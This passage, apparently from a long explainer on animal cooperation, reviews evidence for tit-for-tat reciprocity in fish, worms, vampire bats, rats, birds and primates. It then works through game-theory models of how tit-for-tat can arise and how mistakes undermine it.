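Two other findings suggest that fish do remember their partners. *Tit for Tat* (Milinski, Külling and Kettler, 1990) reported that sticklebacks came to "trust" a partner that had cooperated. Dugatkin and Alfieri found that guppies prefer to associate with the more cooperative of two fish they have inspected with. This is harder to explain as just staying close together. But trust that builds over several visits depends on more than the last move, and preferring a cooperative companion is partner choice rather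 than copying.

### Measuring the danger

Answering Lazarus and Metcalfe's question about payoffs required measuring how dangerous inspection is. Using data on the risk to sticklebacks at different distances from a pike, Geoffrey Parker and Milinski calculated in 1997 that two cooperating fish should go much closer to the pike than a fish on its own.

However, they also found that two selfish fish can end up side by side. Within a certain range of distances, if one fish moves, the other does best by drawing level with it. A fish may therefore keep level with its partner because that is best for it at that moment, even without any threat of later retaliation, which makes matching much weaker evidence for tit-for-tat.

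More recent work has moved further from the prisoner's dilemma. *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test* (Padget, Fawcett and Darden, 2023) treats inspection as a volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group. If no other fish will inspect, a fish does better by inspecting alone, as in the example with B = 5. The theory predicts that each fish will inspect less often in a larger group, because another fish is more likely to do it.

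The team put groups of 5, 10 or 20 female guppies in a pool with a moving clay model of a pike cichlid, one of their natural predators. Contrary to the prediction, fish in the large groups inspected the model more often than those in smaller groups, and there was some evidence that fish in the middle-sized groups inspected it least. So the simple form of the volunteer's dilemma does not explain guppy behaviour well either. The experiment did not test whether a guppy copies its partner's last move, so it did not retest the claims of the 1980s.

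### Trading eggs

Some animals produce eggs and sperm at the same time but cannot fertilise their own eggs. Eggs take far more resources to make than sperm, so each member of a pair would do better to fertilise the other's eggs and keep its own for later. In egg trading, the two resolve this conflict by taking turns providing eggs.

Fischer (1980), in *The relationship between mating system and simultaneous hermaphroditism*, described the practice in the black hamlet, a coral reef fish. A hamlet courts by advertising that it has ripe eggs. It then releases them in several small parcels, usually to the same partner, and the two generally swap roles after each parcel.

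Small parcels limit what a cheat can take. Suppose a hamlet has 100 eggs. If it releases them all at once and its partner leaves after fertilising them, it has no eggs left to trade. If it releases them in five parcels of 20 and its partner leaves after the first, it still has 80 eggs to offer another fish. Parcels also turn one exchange into several, so each fish gives up less per round and has more to gain from the next one. In the terms used earlier, parcels reduce c and raise w, but they also reduce b because each fish receives fewer eggs per round.

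Chalk bass, a related species, keep the same partner for well beyond one day. Hart, Kratter and Crowley (2016), in *Partner fidelity and reciprocal investments in the mating system*, found that pairs stayed together until one or both fish disappeared. Partners produced similar numbers of eggs each day and exchanged similar numbers of parcels. About 20% of the fish they watched also fertilised or exchanged a few parcels with other partners.

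Reciprocity would produce this pattern, but two fish of similar size could also produce similar numbers of eggs without responding to each other. Hart and colleagues observed the fish without changing what either partner gave. To show that the exchange is conditional, researchers would need to stop one fish from releasing eggs and see whether its partner stops too.

Cheating also may not benefit the fish. A hamlet that releases eggs gets offspring from them even if its partner gives nothing back, and a partner that leaves with its own eggs has to find another fish to trade with. Crowley and Hart (2007), in *Evolutionary stability of egg trading and parceling in simultaneous hermaphrodites*, modelled the exchange in chalk bass and concluded that it is stable as by-product mutualism, meaning that each fish does best by trading anyway. If so, the fish do not need tit-for-tat to deter cheating.

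### The worms

The marine worm *Ophryotrocha diadema* provides better evidence, because researchers can keep pairs in small bowls and control who meets whom. One strain lays yellow eggs and another lays white, so researchers can easily see which worm laid which clutch. A worm may put up to 38% of its body's resources into one clutch, and almost nothing into sperm.

Young worms produce only sperm, so they can fertilise eggs but can't give any in return. Sella (1988), in *Reciprocation, Reproductive Success, and Safeguards Against Cheating in a Hermaphroditic Polychaete Worm*, compared 72 pairs of mature worms with 72 pairs of one mature worm and one young male. Over ten days, mature worms paired with young males waited longer between clutches and laid fewer of them, whereas tit-for-tat would require them to stop laying altogether.

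Sella suggested that these worms divide their eggs over time. They lay small clutches often, whereas hamlets split a ripe clutch into parcels, and they lay less often when their partner provides no eggs in return. The experiment's weakness is that a young male differs from a mature worm in more than its failure to provide eggs, so the mature worm might have been responding to its partner's age or smell.

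In *Egg-trading worms start reciprocation with caution, respond with confidence*, Lorenzi, Schleicherová and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at how the exchange begins. They set up 144 pairs of mature worms, some matched in size and some not, and counted their eggs every day for three weeks. Larger worms can lay more eggs, so they have more to give back.

Large worms waited an average of 2.9 days before laying their first clutch with a large partner, and 4.5 days with a small one. Worms that laid second produced first clutches about twice as large as those of worms that laid first, mainly because large worms laid more eggs when they had already received some. The analysis accounted for how long each worm had waited before laying, since more eggs ripen during a longer wait. Over the three weeks, worms gave more eggs to partners that gave more, even after the analysis controlled for the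 giver's body size.

Lorenzi and colleagues argue that only conditional reciprocity predicts this pattern. They reject pseudo-reciprocity because it predicts that a worm should lay just as readily for a poor partner as for a good one. This argument is slightly too strong, since many animals invest more when they have a more attractive mate, whether or not they expect anything back. When the researchers gave worms a choice, the worms preferred larger and more mature partners. The match between eggs given and eggs received is stronger evidence for reciprocity, and the same laboratory had also found it in 2018.

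The evidence of a temptation to cheat is better for the worms than for the fish. Some mature worms withhold their eggs and only fertilise other worms' eggs. Lorenzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which such worms lived 70% longer. A longer life gives a worm more chances to mate, so withholding eggs could benefit it.

The worms also show that an animal needs few abilities to reciprocate. There is no evidence that they recognise one another individually, but they lay mucus trails that lead them back to the nest, where they are likely to meet the same partner again. Axelrod and Hamilton had suggested that a fixed meeting place could replace recognition.

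Of these cases, the worms fit tit-for-tat best, but only loosely. A tit-for-tat player cooperates fully in the first round, whereas a large worm starts with a small clutch. A decisive test would stop a worm's partner from giving eggs for a while and then let it start again, to see whether the worm stops and resumes in response. Worms kept in pairs in bowls also can't choose their partners. When several partners are available, worms often put less into eggs and compete to fertilise other worms' eggs, and established pairs can break up.

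### Why egg trading is rare

Researchers have documented egg trading only in one group of sea basses and one genus of worms, even though hermaphrodites occur in 24 of the 34 animal phyla. In *The Evolution of Egg Trading in Simultaneous Hermaphrodites*, Peña, Nöldeke and Puebla (2020) used a mathematical model with three strategies to ask why. Traders release eggs only if the partner also has eggs, providers release eggs to any partner, and withholders never release their eggs but use them to attract traders. Traders sometimes detect withholders and refuse them.

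The outcome depends on how often animals meet. If mates are scarce, traders lose to providers because their eggs may go bad while they wait for a suitable partner. If mates are very common, withholders do well because they can easily find another trader to exploit.

In one hypothetical case, eggs go bad at the same rate as animals produce them, traders detect half of the withholders, and animals without eggs meet mates a tenth as often as those with eggs. By the model's formulas, traders can then take over from providers and keep out withholders if an animal with eggs meets between about 3.1 and 10.2 potential mates in the average time it takes to produce a batch of eggs. If traders never detect withholders, no meeting rate lets them keep out both rivals, because withholders can invade when meetings are frequent and providers can invade when they are rare.

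Peña and colleagues make clear that these traders do not play tit-for-tat, because they respond to whether a partner has eggs now rather than to what it did last time. The model leaves out parcels, which would help traders detect partners that withhold eggs and would limit the loss when they miss one.

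## Do birds and mammals repay help?

Several birds and mammals repay help. In the best experiments, pied flycatchers and Norway rats gave less help to individual partners that had failed to help them. The evidence for vampire bats, the most famous example of tit-for-tat in nature, is weaker than textbooks have suggested. The bats, like starlings and chimpanzees, seem to exchange help over months or years, but nobody has shown that any of these animals copy a partner's last move.

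### Blood sharing in vampire bats

Common vampire bats feed only on blood and die after about 70 hours without it. On a given night, 18% of bats fail to feed, according to a figure cited by Carter (2015) in *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*. A bat that comes home hungry can survive if a roost-mate regurgitates blood for it.

The biologist Gerald Wilkinson studied food sharing among vampire bats in Costa Rica for 26 months between 1978 and 1983, lying inside hollow trees and watching the bats above him through binoculars. In an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Wilkinson 1984*, he recalled seeing food sharing only a couple of times in the first six months. He had assumed kinship would explain all of it.

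Of the 110 donations Wilkinson recorded, 77 were from mothers to their young. Adult females also fed other adults, mainly close relatives and bats they often roosted with. Kinship and time spent roosting together each helped predict who fed whom. He used time spent roosting together to estimate w, the chance of meeting again, which he took from Axelrod and Hamilton's article.

Sharing blood probably helps the recipient more than it harms the donor. A bat loses weight quickly after a meal and more slowly as it goes hungry, so the same amount of blood gives a hungry bat more time than it takes from a full one. If a full bat lost 1% of its weight an hour and a hungry one lost 0.3%, a donation worth 5% of a bat's weight would bring the donor 5 hours closer to starvation but give the recipient almost 17 hours. With these made-up rates, c/b is 0.3, so helping is worthwhile if the chance that the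 recipient will return the help is above 30%.

The comparison with tit-for-tat rests mainly on a small experiment that Wilkinson did on his last trip. He kept nine bats, nearly all unrelated, in a converted bedroom, took out one at a time, let it go hungry and put it back. He saw 13 donations. On six occasions a bat had the chance to feed one that had fed it before, and it did so on four, more often than expected by chance, though six occasions are not much evidence for such a well-known claim. Richard Dawkins heard Wilkinson describe the work at Oxford and used it as an example of tit-for-tat in the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*.

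Critics suggested other explanations. Peter Hammerstein proposed in 2003 that the captive bats had mistaken strangers for relatives because the cage held hardly any real relatives. Tim Clutton-Brock proposed in 2009 that hungry bats pester others into feeding them. Carter and Wilkinson tested both ideas on a captive colony of relatives and non-relatives that had lived together for more than two years. They kept 20 bats without food for 24 hours at a time and filmed what happened when each one returned to the colony.

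Other bats fed the hungry one on 48 of the 52 days. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were essentially unrelated, close to the 67% expected if bats ignored kinship. The best predictor of how much food one bat gave another was how much it had received from that bat. In the statistical model, this was 8.5 times as important as relatedness. Leaving aside mothers feeding their young, donors started 62% of the feeding bouts, so pestering by hungry bats does not easily explain the sharing.

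These results make it unlikely that the bats were feeding non-relatives by mistake or only to stop them begging. But Wilkinson told Sridhar that his own hungry bats had begged for food, and suggested that Carter's donors were more generous because captive bats get all the food they need. The correlation also doesn't show that receiving food causes a bat to give food to others.

### Preventing bats from sharing

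Carter temporarily stopped pairs of bats from sharing food, to test whether a bat's giving depends on what it gets back. The seven pairs were all female, and four were mothers with adult daughters. In three rounds over three weeks, Carter kept both members of each pair hungry at the same time, so that neither could feed the other but other bats could still feed both. If bats copied their partner's last move, they should have given less once they could share again.

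Donors did not give detectably less after a period when they could not feed their partners. While a bat's main donor was unavailable, the bat received an average of 227 fewer seconds of feeding, and other bats did not make up the difference. Once sharing was possible again, donors fed their partners for an average of 21 seconds less than before, with a 95% confidence interval from 177 seconds less to 136 seconds more. Carter told National Geographic (2015) that the donors gave even more afterwards, like someone being especially generous to a friend they had been unable to help, but the thesis data show no detectable change in either direction.

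The experiment had several weaknesses. In an online post about the published version, *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015), Carter explains that the experiment had to end early and in one sense failed. Three of the 14 bats received nothing from their partner even before the interruption, which left 11 to analyse. Eight of those were mothers or daughters, and a mother can gain from feeding her daughter even if the daughter never repays her.

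The partners also never refused to help, because each was either absent or too hungry to have any food to give. A bat might tolerate that but still stop feeding a well-fed partner that refused to share. So the experiment is evidence against a literal form of tit-for-tat, but it does not show how bats respond to cheats.

Vampire bats also don't start by helping strangers, whereas a tit-for-tat player would. When Carter housed five females caught at sites 20 to 90 kilometres apart, they groomed each other more over time, but none fed another in trials that ran until day 36. First encounters did not strongly predict long-term cooperative relationships, according to a later study that scored the first six hours after strangers met (*Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions*).

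Having many established partners seems to matter for a hungry bat. Females that had fed more bats in earlier years had more donors during the experiment, and the number of donors accounted for about half the variation in how much food a bat received. Feeding non-relatives may work as insurance, because a bat with several donors is less likely to starve when one is away.

### Food and grooming in Norway rats

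The rat experiments test tit-for-tat better because researchers can control whether a partner helps. In 2008 Claudia Rutte and Michael Taborsky trained rats to pull a lever that delivered food to another rat but not to themselves. Carter reports that rats pulled 20% more often after receiving help from rats they did not know. If the help had come from their current partner, pulling rose by a further 51%. The rats were therefore responding mainly to what that partner had done, although they also showed some generalised reciprocity.

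Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012), in *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor*, paired 14 unrelated rats with partners that either provided food or did not. The rats gave more to the partners that had provided food. When the researchers made the mechanism for giving food harder to pull, the rats reduced their help to unhelpful partners more than their help to helpful ones. This fits the theory, in which the benefit of helping depends on both the loss to the helper and the chance of a return. The rats still gave unhelpful partners some help, whereas strict tit-for-tat would require them to refuse.

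Pulling a lever for another rat is a trained behaviour, and critics often object that rats may never do anything like it in nature. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* cites two later studies in which rats of wild descent returned grooming, which they do without training. Manon Schweinfurth and Taborsky also reported in 2018 that rats trade one kind of help for another, giving more food to partners that had groomed them and more grooming to partners that had given them food. This makes it less likely that the rats were only imitating what they had just seen.

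Other laboratories have put rats in boxes designed to reproduce the prisoner's dilemma. Charron, Talbot and Plamondon (2025), in *Exploring rodent prosociality*, describe a box in which each of two rats could press a lever or leave it alone. Each rat got one food pellet if neither pressed, and neither got any if both pressed. If only one pressed, it got five pellets and the other got none. Sometimes neither rat pressed, and both got food.

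However, the payoffs do not quite make a prisoner's dilemma. When its partner presses, a rat gets nothing whether it presses or not, so cooperating with a defector leaves it no worse off than defecting. Two rats could also do better by taking turns to press, averaging 2.5 pellets each per round instead of one. A rat that holds back in this box shows some self-restraint, but this is poor evidence for tit-for-tat. Carter notes that blue jays did not learn tit-for-tat in a laboratory version of the game with no natural or social cues, and argues that such tasks may fail to trigger behaviour that evolved for other situations.

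### Birds that refuse to join a mob

Pied flycatchers provide the best evidence from wild birds. When an owl appears near a nest, nearby birds may gather to call and swoop at it, which biologists call mobbing. According to Carter, a team led by Indrikis Krams tested whether pairs of flycatchers mob for neighbours that have mobbed for them. The team used sets of three nest boxes, each occupied by a breeding pair, which we can call A, B and C:

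1. The researchers put a fake owl at A's box. C could come to help, but the researchers were holding B captive, so B could not.
2. They then put owls at B's and C's boxes at the same time. In 30 of 32 trials, A went to help C.
3. Finally, they put an owl at B's box alone. In 8 of 9 trials, C joined B and A did not.

In the last step, A did not help B, which had earlier failed to come to A's aid. A had no other neighbour to help at the time, so it was not just preferring the better of two. C had no such history with B and went to help it, which fits a rule of cooperating with a neighbour until it defects.

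A later experiment tested whether A treats refusal differently from absence. The researchers removed B in both conditions, but in one they also played recordings of B's alarm calls, so that B seemed to be nearby and unwilling to help. After the recordings, A helped B in only 2 of 20 cases, compared with 20 of 21 when B had been absent and silent. A literal tit-for-tat player would respond the same way in both conditions, because it receives no help in either.

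Richard Connor suggested that A might stay away from B to avoid catching parasites, which is possible because a bird that calls but does not come might be ill. Leimar and McNamara point out that joining a mob may benefit a neighbour even if its help is never repaid, because birds that join later face less danger and a bigger mob is better at driving the predator off. Birds of other species join in too, and repaying them would require surprisingly advanced abilities.

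This kind of self-interest is enough to explain helping only when the boxes are close together. At 20 to 24 metres apart, flycatchers always helped their neighbours, even those that had not helped them. At 69 to 84 metres, they helped only neighbours that had helped before. A nearby owl is a danger to both families, so mobbing it is worthwhile regardless of what the neighbours do. An owl farther away is mostly a danger to the neighbours, so their past help matters. The parasite explanation does not predict this difference, because a sick neighbour should be at least as worrying when it lives nearby.

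Male songbirds sometimes retaliate in a similar way. Neighbours that know each other often become less aggressive at their shared border, so cooperation here means restraint, as it does in bacteria. When researchers used recordings to simulate an intrusion by a neighbour, hooded warblers became more aggressive towards that neighbour. Song sparrows also retaliated against the intruder but not against other neighbours. But a male has good reason to defend his territory immediately after a neighbour intrudes, even if the threat of retaliation would never change the neighbour's behaviour.

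Great tit parents tend to take turns bringing food to their chicks. Each parent feeds them about 25% more slowly when its partner has not yet taken a turn than when it has. This is a quick but only partial response to the partner's last move. A parent that stopped completely would harm its own young.

### Superb starlings

In some species, animals may take years to repay help. Superb starlings in Kenya live in groups in which non-breeding birds help breeding pairs feed their chicks and guard their nests. For *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Alexis Earl and colleagues followed nine groups through 40 breeding seasons over 20 years and analysed more than 12,000 visits to 410 nests.

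Superb starlings often go back to helping after they start breeding, so a breeder can later repay a bird that helped it. Biologists usually assume that this cannot happen in such species, because a bird that starts breeding rarely goes back to helping. Among the starlings whose complete life history the team knew, 73% switched roles more than once. The team found 528 pairs in which each bird could have helped the other, and in 142 of them (27%) both did. The average delay between helping and receiving help was 272 days, or about two breeding seasons.

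With kinship accounted for, a bird's rate of helping was 169% higher if one of the parents at the nest was a reciprocal partner. This was not just generalised reciprocity, because the total help a bird received from its group did not explain the pattern. Future mating cannot fully explain it either, because 69 of the 142 pairs were the same sex. The effect came from birds that had moved into the group. Females that stayed where they hatched never bred there, so they could not receive help in return. Among males that stayed, the team could not separate reciprocity from kinship.

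The analysis counted two birds as reciprocal partners if the return help came at any time in the 20 years, before or after the help being measured. It therefore shows that a bird gives more help to those that also help it, but not that the first favour causes the second. Two starlings might help each other for years because they get along or nest close by, although a separate test made location an unlikely explanation. To show cause, researchers would have to change how much one bird seems to help. Earl and colleagues suggest doing this with recorded calls, as others have done with dwarf mongooses. In that experiment, researchers used calls to make particular mongooses seem to keep watch more often, and their group-mates groomed them more later that day.

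The starlings also show how easily researchers can miss slow reciprocity. Three breeding seasons of data were enough to detect that birds favoured relatives, but detecting reciprocal helping took at least 27 seasons, so a ten-year study would have missed it.

### Mice and chimpanzees

Mice return comfort, but apparently not to a particular partner. In *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, Sun, Hong and Wu (2026) stressed male mice by briefly restraining them, then put each with another male. In one group the two could touch, and the unstressed mouse often groomed the stressed one, while in the other a wire mesh kept them apart. The researchers later stressed a different mouse and watched how the previously stressed mouse treated it.

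Males that had been comforted groomed the new mouse more than males that had been behind the mesh did, even one or two days later. When the stressed mouse was the original helper, the comforted males groomed it about as much as they groomed a new one. That fits generalised reciprocity better than tit-for-tat. But this comparison was between separate experiments with 12 to 24 mice in each group, so it could have missed a modest preference for the original helper. Females groomed less overall, and earlier comfort made no clear difference to how much they groomed.

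Mice that had received more grooming from a helper later groomed that helper more. This correlation came from only 13 mice, and it could mean that some pairs got on better than others. The difference between the mice that could touch and those that could not is stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which mice could touch.

The results from chimpanzees are mixed. According to Carter, wild chimpanzees appear to exchange grooming, food, sex and support in fights, and these exchanges roughly balance over the long term. In two laboratory experiments, Alicia Melis and colleagues found no clear evidence that chimpanzees helped more after a partner had helped them. Sarah Brosnan and colleagues also reported in 2009 that chimpanzees did not develop this kind of reciprocity in an experimental task.

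One explanation for the difference is that the chimpanzees were already friends before the experiment. An animal that has groomed and fed with another for years has little reason to change its behaviour because of what happens in one morning. Several primatologists have suggested that primates combine many kinds of help into a general feeling about a partner, so that grooming early in the week can lead to sharing meat several days later. This would also explain why primates seem to repay help more promptly when they do not know a partner well.

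This idea is plausible but hard to test. A strong friendship can explain why almost any short experiment finds no reciprocity, and a general feeling about the partner can explain almost any long-term balance of help. A good test would follow pairs that start as strangers and control how helpful each partner is over several months.

### Choosing partners or changing how one treats them

Animals that live in groups usually give the most help to those that help them most. *Reciprocity in group-living animals* argues that this pattern results from both partner choice (choosing which partners to help) and partner control (changing how one treats a single partner, as in tit-for-tat).

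Suppose animal A normally gives six units of help a week to B and four to C, and then B stops helping. The possible responses differ as follows:

| A's response | Help to B | Help to C |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 4 |
| Partner control | 0 | 4 |
| Partner choice | 0 | 10 |

Researchers cannot tell these apart from a record of who helped whom before B stopped. They need to change B's behaviour and measure what happens to both partners.

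In vampire bats, comparing different pairs gives a different picture from following the same pairs over time. When Carter compared pairs, the food a bat received from a partner accounted for 27% of the variation in how much it gave. Across successive trials within pairs, the amount last received accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the next donation, which was not distinguishable from zero. The figure was 8% when donations were measured as a share of all the food the hungry bat received. So bats have regular partners, but the amount a partner last gave is a very poor guide to how much it will get next time.

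When capuchin monkeys were tested in pairs, a monkey that let its partner take more food tended to be allowed more in return. In tests with three monkeys, where each could choose between partners, this link was weaker, and the quality of two monkeys' relationship best predicted how much food one let the other take. Tests with only two animals can therefore make tit-for-tat seem more important than it is in a group.

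### Why pseudo-reciprocity is hard to exclude

An animal that adjusts its behavior to its partner's may also benefit from the partner in ways that don't depend on that adjustment. A bat that saves a roost-mate from starving keeps alive a partner that may later feed it, and that also grooms it and keeps it warm. *Reciprocity versus pseudo‐reciprocity* calls this stake in the partner's survival interdependence, and argues that most long-term relationships combine it with some response to the partner's behavior.

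We can add this to the earlier rule for when helping is worthwhile. Let a share s of the benefit b come back to the helper automatically, and let a further share p come back because the partner repays help. Helping is then worthwhile when

(s + p)b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the two shares must add up to more than one third. If s is 0.4, the helper gains 1.2 automatically and doesn't need repayment. If s is 0.1, it gains only 0.3 automatically, so p must be above 0.23. In pure pseudo-reciprocity p is zero, and in the standard model of tit-for-tat s is zero. Both shares are probably above zero in most long relationships in nature.

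Few researchers can measure s and p separately. Keeping a bat hungry stops it from helping, but it also increases the bat's need, which may make its partner more generous. Removing the bat deprives its partner of company as well as help. The flycatcher experiment came closer to separating the two because changing the distance between nests changed how much each pair gained automatically from driving off a neighbour's owl. When that gain was large, the birds helped even neighbours that had not helped them before.

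### Why reviewers disagree

Hammerstein and Clutton-Brock both concluded that good evidence for reciprocity in animals is rare. Clutton-Brock argued that most apparent cases are better explained by immediate shared benefits, pseudo-reciprocity or one animal pressuring another. Schweinfurth and Josep Call reviewed about 130 studies of primates and concluded instead that primates often repay help, although the two sides mostly accept the same observations.

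Carter blames a definition that became narrower over time. Trivers counted almost any delayed mutual benefit as reciprocity. In the 1980s some researchers objected that the term had come to cover monogamy and sex, and wanted to limit it to help that reduces the helper's fitness. Others began to ask whether each case matched tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma. Participants in a workshop that decade had already concluded that reciprocity might be very rare or quite common, and that "this depends on how the phenomenon is defined".

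Researchers in different fields also used different terms. Those who studied plants and their microbes found that partners adjust what they give, but called this "sanctions" or "partner choice", so reviews of reciprocity tended to leave it out. Researchers who studied mammals and birds kept the word "reciprocity" and applied a stricter standard to it.

Carter is right that much of the dispute is about words, but not all of it is. The sceptics' strongest point is that much of the evidence from primates, starlings and bats consists of correlations between giving and receiving. Having many such studies does not solve this, because they can all share the same weakness. But some sceptics have been too quick to treat a possible alternative as the better explanation. Hammerstein's account of the bats predicted that they would feed almost only relatives when relatives were present, and this turned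 out to be wrong.

Many of the experiments that found no repayment of help used unfamiliar machines, animals that could not choose their partners, or sessions too short to change an old relationship. They are good evidence that animals do not apply tit-for-tat to every task, but weak evidence about how the same animals behave in their own groups.

### Which animals come closest to tit-for-tat?

Flycatchers a moderate distance apart help a new neighbour and stop helping one that has refused to help them, as tit-for-tat requires. The experiments described here did not test whether the birds would help again once the neighbour resumed mobbing. The birds also still help a neighbour that failed to help because it was away, so their rule is more discriminating than tit-for-tat.

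Norway rats come fairly close to tit-for-tat. They respond to what a particular partner did, and the last encounter seems to matter most, but they give an unhelpful partner less help rather than none. Great tit parents make similar partial adjustments within a single day. Territorial songbirds retaliate against the neighbour that provoked them, though this may be ordinary territorial defence.

Vampire bats, superb starlings and chimpanzees have lasting partners and give more to those that give to them, but a single missed favour has little visible effect. Direct reciprocity may still sustain these relationships if animals gradually abandon partners that never help. Detecting that would take experiments as long as the relationships themselves, which in starlings could mean most of a researcher's career.

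## Can tit-for-tat evolve in a population that never cooperates?

Tit-for-tat can evolve among defectors, but a single tit-for-tat player in a large population has almost no chance, because it loses a little to each defector and meets nobody who returns its help. Tit-for-tat players can spread only if they meet each other often enough. This may happen because they live near relatives, through luck in a small population, or by building on a response that evolved for another use. Cooperation is also hard to keep, because tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes and lets unconditional cooperators build up until defectors can return.

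### The share that tit-for-tat needs

Suppose that a share x of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and partners meet at random. Over a whole partnership, a tit-for-tat player earns (b − c)/(1 − w) with another tit-for-tat player and −c with a defector. A defector earns b with a tit-for-tat player and nothing with another defector. The average payoffs are:

tit-for-tat: x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)c

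always-defect: xb

The two payoffs are equal when the share of tit-for-tat is

x* = c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)).

Above x*, tit-for-tat spreads, and below it, tit-for-tat declines. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold depends on w as follows:

| Continuation probability w | Average number of rounds | Share needed, x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

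At w = 0.9, for example, tit-for-tat players earn an average of 1.1 if they make up 10% of the population, and defectors earn 0.3. If they make up 3%, they lose an average of 0.37 and defectors earn 0.09. The threshold falls as partnerships get longer because a tit-for-tat player loses c to a defector only once but gains from another tit-for-tat player in every round.

Even a threshold of 5.6% is hard to reach, because in a population of 10,000 it means 556 players, and mutation is very unlikely to produce that many at the same time.

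### Starting among relatives

Axelrod and Hamilton suggested in 1981 that tit-for-tat could start in a cluster, particularly a cluster of relatives. Let r be the chance that a tit-for-tat player's partner also plays tit-for-tat because the two share an ancestor or live close together. If tit-for-tat is rare overall, nearly all defectors meet only other defectors and earn about 0. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if

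r(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − r)c > 0, which rearranges to r > c(1 − w)/(b − wc).

With b = 3 and c = 1, r must be above 4.8% at w = 0.9 and above 20% at w = 0.5. The 20% threshold is much lower than the 50% needed when partners meet at random, because most defectors never meet a tit-for-tat player they could exploit. If partners meet only once (w = 0), the condition becomes r > c/b, which is Hamilton's rule for helping relatives. Kinship and repeated meetings therefore reinforce each other. At w = 0.9, tit-for-tat could start among first cousins (r = 0.125), although selection would not favour helping them unconditionally.

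Once tit-for-tat is common, it no longer needs relatives, because w > c/b is enough to keep defectors out.

Living close together has the same effect. Suppose each player on a large chessboard plays a separate match with each of its eight neighbours. At w = 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns −8, while the defectors beside it earn 3. Two tit-for-tat players side by side each earn 20 from the other and lose 7 to defectors, which leaves 13. A defector touching both of them earns 6, the most any defector gets. At w = 0.5, two tit-for-tat players are not enough, but a square block of four is. Each player in the block earns 7, and no defector earns more than 6.

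Clustering can help even players without memory. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, describes a model from 1992 in which each square goes to the best-scoring player in its neighbourhood. A single unconditional cooperator dies out, but a block of four can establish itself. In *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, the simulation starts with unconditional cooperators, defectors, tit-for-tat players and players that move at random, scattered over a grid. Defectors spread briefly, but then tit-for-tat predominates, as long as the players make no mistakes.

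Many organisms meet this condition. Bacteria that divide on a surface stay next to their own copies. Clusters also helped the *E. coli* that evolved to feed each other, although these bacteria were not playing tit-for-tat. Wild vampire bats share blood mostly with their young, so sharing with non-relatives may have evolved from care for relatives. This is plausible, but nobody can observe which habit evolved first.

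### Luck in small populations

In a small population, chance alone can take tit-for-tat past the threshold. At w = 0.9, passing it takes 6 tit-for-tat players in a population of 100, but 56 in a population of 1,000. If selection had no effect, a single mutant's descendants would have a one in six chance of ever numbering 6, and a one in 56 chance of ever numbering 56. The real chances are lower, because selection works against tit-for-tat while it is rare.

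Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, asked when selection still favours the mutant overall. In a population of N, a mutation that doesn't affect fitness has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, so selection favours a mutant if its chance is higher than that. When payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction and N is not too small, the answer is the one-third rule. As Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak state it, selection favours a strategy taking over if the strategy is fitter than the residents when it makes up one third of the population.

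The one-third figure is a weighted average of the mutant's share of the population. To take over, the mutant's descendants must pass through every share from nearly 0 to 1, but most lineages die out early, so what happens at low shares matters more. An advantage at share x has weight 1 − x. With these weights, the average of x between 0 and 1 is (1/6)/(1/2), or one third.

For tit-for-tat, the rule means that x* must be below one third, which is the case when

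w > 3c/(b + 2c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, selection helps tit-for-tat get started only if w is above 0.6. Tit-for-tat can resist defectors once it is common if w is above 0.33, so between 0.33 and 0.6 it could survive but would have to become common without the help of selection.

The advantage can be small. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) calculated that a single tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors has a 1.3% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a mutation that has no effect. The calculation assumes partnerships so long that the loss in the first round no longer matters. In nature, this route is most plausible for species that live in many small groups, where the same mutation can fail repeatedly before it succeeds in one group.

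### Building on an existing response

A defector that already responds to its partner may need only a small change to become a cooperator. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes how this could happen with suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Among defectors, it never sees any cooperation to copy, so it always defects and earns the same as its neighbours. It can therefore become more common by chance.

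A mutant may then appear that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its partner after that. Against always-defect, it loses c twice, if there is a second round. But against a suspicious player, its first cooperative move starts a run of mutual cooperation that lasts for the rest of the match. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the mutant earns −1.9 from a defector and 17 from a suspicious player. It therefore does better than the residents once suspicious players make up about 10% of the population, even if it is the only one of its kind. By the same calculation, ordinary tit-for-tat can also invade at about 10%.

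This works only if the ability to respond to a partner is harmless while it has no effect on cooperation. If the organism has to spend energy on it, selection will tend to remove it. An ability that is already useful for something else avoids this problem. Songbirds that know their neighbours' songs, for example, can use that knowledge to defend a territory even if they never help a neighbour. *P. aeruginosa* may have become a retaliator by connecting a damage sensor to weapon-building steps it already had. These examples make the route plausible, but researchers have not traced it in any species.

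### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Getting started is only half of the problem. Suppose that two tit-for-tat players, A and B, have been cooperating (C) and A defects (D) by mistake in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| **B** | C | C | D | C | D | C |

The two now take turns defecting, and with b = 3 and c = 1 each averages 1 a round instead of 2. A second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to lead both to defect. Mutual defection lasts until another mistake. Over a very long match, the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half taking turns defecting and a quarter both defecting. The average payoff is again 1 a round, however rare mistakes are.

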